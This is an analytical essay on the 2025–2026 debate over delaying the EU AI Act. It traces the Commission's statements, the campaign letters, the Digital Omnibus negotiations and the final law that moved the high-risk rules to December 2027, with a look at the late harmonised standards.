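Most of the big developers signed the code anyway. The Commission's list of signatories at the start of August had about 25 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

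Google and Amazon signed the finished code and Meta refused, so CCIA's members disagreed on whether it was acceptable. Mistral, which had asked on 3 July for a two-year delay, signed the code within a month. It may still have wanted a delay, but the GPAI duties began on 2 August as planned, and signing the code was probably the easiest way to comply once it could no longer hope to postpone them.

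## The case for keeping the dates, and the Commission's response

The best-known appeal against a pause came on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the code of practice. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), digital rights groups, consumer organisations and academics asked Virkkunen and two other commissioners to leave the Act and its dates alone. The signatories included EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, and the consumer organisation BEUC. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) lists 52 signatories, including individual experts, while Stieffatre, in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, counts 43 associations.

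The Commission had ruled out a pause five days earlier, so the signatories were mainly worried about the package of simplified digital rules it planned for the end of the year. They wrote that simplification should not "drive deregulation, especially in the absence of credible evidence" that it was necessary or would work. They thought even targeted amendments could weaken fundamental rights and legal certainty. Their demand for evidence was fair, since Kristersson had given no estimate of what the missing standards cost companies, though nobody disputed that the standards were late.

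### Arguments against a pause

A delay would most harm the people whom AI systems assess. Suppose CV-sorting software marks down applicants over 55. Under the high-risk rules, its maker must check the training data for such bias before selling the software. Until those rules apply, a rejected applicant can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, but must first suspect that something went wrong. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in a press release quoted by IAPP that a delay would also help companies that want less regulation overall. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, found a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needs.

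Both sides said they wanted legal certainty. Supporters of a pause attributed companies' uncertainty to the missing guidance, while opponents blamed the talk of a pause. Virkkunen partly agreed with the opponents. Andrews reports that in June she said the discussion had "already created much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to engage with the process.

Governments may have responded in the same way. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group that signed the July letter, called the debate a "vicious circle" because countries that expected a delay could put off naming their supervisory authorities, according to Agence Europe. The lack of authorities then became another reason for a delay. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers the missing authorities a more substantial problem than the late standards, because the Act can't work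 without anyone to enforce it. It is hard to know how many governments were late because they expected a pause.

Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells told Andrews that people should not treat a delay as a catastrophe. He recalled that data protection authorities had given businesses time to adjust after two court rulings disrupted the rules for sending personal data abroad. In those cases the law still applied but the authorities were lenient, so his example supports a grace period better than a later start date. He also warned companies not to stop preparing.

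Oscar López Águeda, Spain's minister for digital transformation, took a middle position when EU ministers met in early June. He supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks". He noted that the EU already had sandboxes to help companies comply. His phrase could also describe a delay until the standards are ready, which is close to what Kokalari wanted.

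A delay can also be unfair to companies that prepared on time. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak spoke in April 2026 of European companies that "did their homework", though she was complaining about stalled negotiations that left the start date uncertain. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's partial answer was that such companies would be better prepared when the rules began. But a company that has paid for testing and documentation still has to compete with one that can postpone the expense.

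Some opponents thought a pause would look like giving in to the United States. Zenner and Hallensleben, in *Don't abandon our values*, mention reports that Washington had asked the EU to stop enforcing the Act, and argue that the EU should not bargain over its own laws in trade talks. The pressure grew in August, when President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter* (2025), dated 2 September, urged von der Leyen to stand firm. However, Kristersson and the other governments had their own reasons for wanting a delay, and the standards were late for reasons unrelated to Washington.

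Zenner, who worked for Voss, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the standards committee JTC 21, wrote in a personal capacity. They feared that a long suspension would confirm the EU's reputation for writing laws well and enforcing them badly. They wanted a single package of guidance and checklists for small companies, and perhaps one EU agency to enforce all the digital laws. Yet they conceded that giving companies "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". They therefore disagreed with Kokalari mostly about how long a delay should last and what the EU should do in the meantime.

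### The Commission's answers

Virkkunen gave the Commission's first answer at the ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 6 June (Andrews gives the date as 5 June). She said the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" if the standards and guidelines were not ready in time. She did not limit this to the high-risk rules, and the guidelines for GPAI models were also late.

On 25 June, when Privacy Daily asked about Kristersson's call, a Commission spokesperson replied that "all options remain open for consideration at this stage". The Commission had already sent IAPP the same sentence after the ministers' meeting, so it was not a concession to Kristersson.

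Thomas Regnier sounded much firmer on 4 July, the day after the chief executives' letter. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". He explained that Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into the law and the Commission had to enforce it. He named the GPAI duties of August 2025 and the high-risk duties of August 2026, and said there was "very little we can do about it".

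But the Commission could still propose an amendment, and in the same answer Regnier mentioned the coming simplification package.

A journalist then asked whether Virkkunen would decide in August on a delay, as she had told Politico. The journalist said she had also told Politico that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier replied that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". He neither withdrew her promise of a decision nor gave a firm date for it, which left the future of the high-risk rules unclear again minutes after he had ruled out a pause.

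The Commission had still not announced a delay by 22 September, when Yvo Volman, its director for data, spoke to a committee of MEPs. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 competitiveness report had shaped the simplification agenda, had suggested a pause the week before. "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," Volman said, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Euronews took this to mean the Commission was not considering any pause, but a delay to the high-risk rules alone would not have been an "overall" moratorium.

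On 19 November the Commission proposed such a delay, as part of what became the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies would have to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were in place, and the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives the maximum delay as 16 months. The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, gives the condition as the availability of "standards or other support tools", so the rules could have started before every standard was finished. The proposal did not change the start date of the GPAI duties.

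### A reversal or a consistent position

One can read these statements as a reversal under pressure. In July Regnier listed the high-risk dates among the deadlines the Commission had to enforce, and four months later the Commission proposed to move them. The decision may also have come late. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package contained no change to the AI Act's dates. Germany and France publicly asked for a 12-month delay on 18 November, the day before the proposal. The Commission could not have written the proposal in a day, but it could have known what the two governments wanted well before then.

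On the other reading, the Commission consistently refused to change the GPAI rules but left open whether to change the high-risk dates. Since June, Virkkunen had made any delay conditional on the standards. She reportedly told Politico that companies should have a year with the standards before the rules applied. The first standards were due in the second half of 2026, which would mean the high-risk rules could not start before the second half of 2027. The Commission's proposal allowed a delay until December 2027.

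The late standards better explain which rules the Commission wanted to postpone, though its refusal to delay the rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) only became clear on 4 July. In June, "all options" could have included those rules too. Pressure probably explains more about the timing, since the Commission had known for months that the standards were late.

The Commission may also not have had a single position. Zenner told Andrews in June that it was "heavily divided", with different camps fighting each other. If so, Virkkunen's openness and Regnier's firmness may partly reflect an unsettled argument within the Commission.

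### From proposal to law

Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates to make the rules more predictable. The high-risk rules would start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The Council wanted the same dates.

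The negotiations stalled after 12 hours on the night of 28 April. Parliament wanted AI in products such as medical devices and toys to fall mainly under those products' safety laws instead of the AI Act, but the Council resisted. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei warned that this would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to Bracy's *AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Merz had been calling for looser rules on industrial AI, which he said was in a "regulatory straightjacket".

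In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, van Sparrentak calls the breakdown in negotiations a "German EPP coup together with the far right". The group also claims that Merz and von der Leyen gave the orders and that Virkkunen proposed the two-week break. Kokalari, who was negotiating for Parliament, said instead that MEPs had voted for a strong mandate to simplify the Act and needed more time, and that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules.

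The quarrel was about products, not dates, and Parliament's mandate did include looser rules for products. But the EPP took a considerable risk with the delay its own politicians had asked for. According to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026), the original deadline of 2 August 2026 would have stood if the negotiators had not agreed in time. Companies that had counted on the delay would then have had to comply at once.

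On 7 May, the negotiators reached an agreement that moved only machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and allowed the Commission to limit overlapping duties for other products. They also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), Voss welcomes a "regulatory pause" that gives companies more time, a year after his aide had warned against a long pause.

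Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Greens and the Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but welcomed the ban on nude images, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Most Greens voted in favour and most of the Left voted against, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Three groups to the right of the EPP thought the changes too modest and accounted for 135 of the abstentions. The EPP cast 167 votes in favour, with one abstention.

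The Council of the EU (2026) adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The procedure took more than seven months, far longer than the one for the 2025 sustainability delay, which changed only dates.

### What the dates mean for two companies

The table shows when the main duties would start under each version of the timetable for two companies, one that plans to sell new CV-sorting software and another that develops a new general-purpose model.

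| Timetable | Maker of CV-sorting software | GPAI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Original law | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Two-year request by chief executives, July 2025 | August 2028 | August 2027 |
| 12-month request by Germany and France, November 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

The GPAI provider got no delay, while the CV-sorting company got a delay of 16 months, four more than Germany and France had asked for and eight fewer than the chief executives wanted.

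The start date also determines which high-risk systems are exempt from the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act had a similar exemption, but with the earlier start date.

Suppose the company first sells its software in October 2027. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply before the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it designed the software for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030. A 16-month delay can therefore remove protection for much longer than that. Software companies often update their products, which limits the problem, but not every update is significant enough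 to end the exemption, and some companies may now avoid large improvements to keep it.

Keeping the date for GPAI models had a visible effect by November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Under the two-year pause the chief executives wanted, the providers' duties would not have started until August 2027.

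### The standards in late 2026

In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up their work. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and JTC 21 then deals with any remaining comments in the next version of the standard.

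The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July, but Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) dates it to October. They may be referring to different stages of the process, since Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists the standard's adoption on 12 July and its entry into force on 14 October. Whether companies that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity depends on the Commission's review, not on either date.

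EN 18286 covers how a company should organise its development work, documentation and internal checks. A company that sells CV-sorting software also needs to know how to test whether its training data are representative. The other standards will cover this, but they were still in development in October 2026. If any appear after 2 December 2026, companies will have less than the year that Virkkunen reportedly thought they needed. The Commission has still not requested any standards for GPAI models.

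How the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission for more openness about the process. A faster procedure may make this harder, since it leaves outsiders less time to examine the drafts.

Critics of the delay disagree about what the EU should have done instead. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the EU should not have reopened the Act at all, and should have spent its effort on guidance, enforcement and finishing the standards.

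Raposo is right that a new date does not make the high-risk duties easier to meet. But Kristersson's argument about standards was for more time, and the delay will have served that purpose if the remaining standards arrive early enough for companies to use them. Under the new law, the Commission should have the supporting documents ready "in due time". But because Parliament insisted on fixed dates, the high-risk rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.
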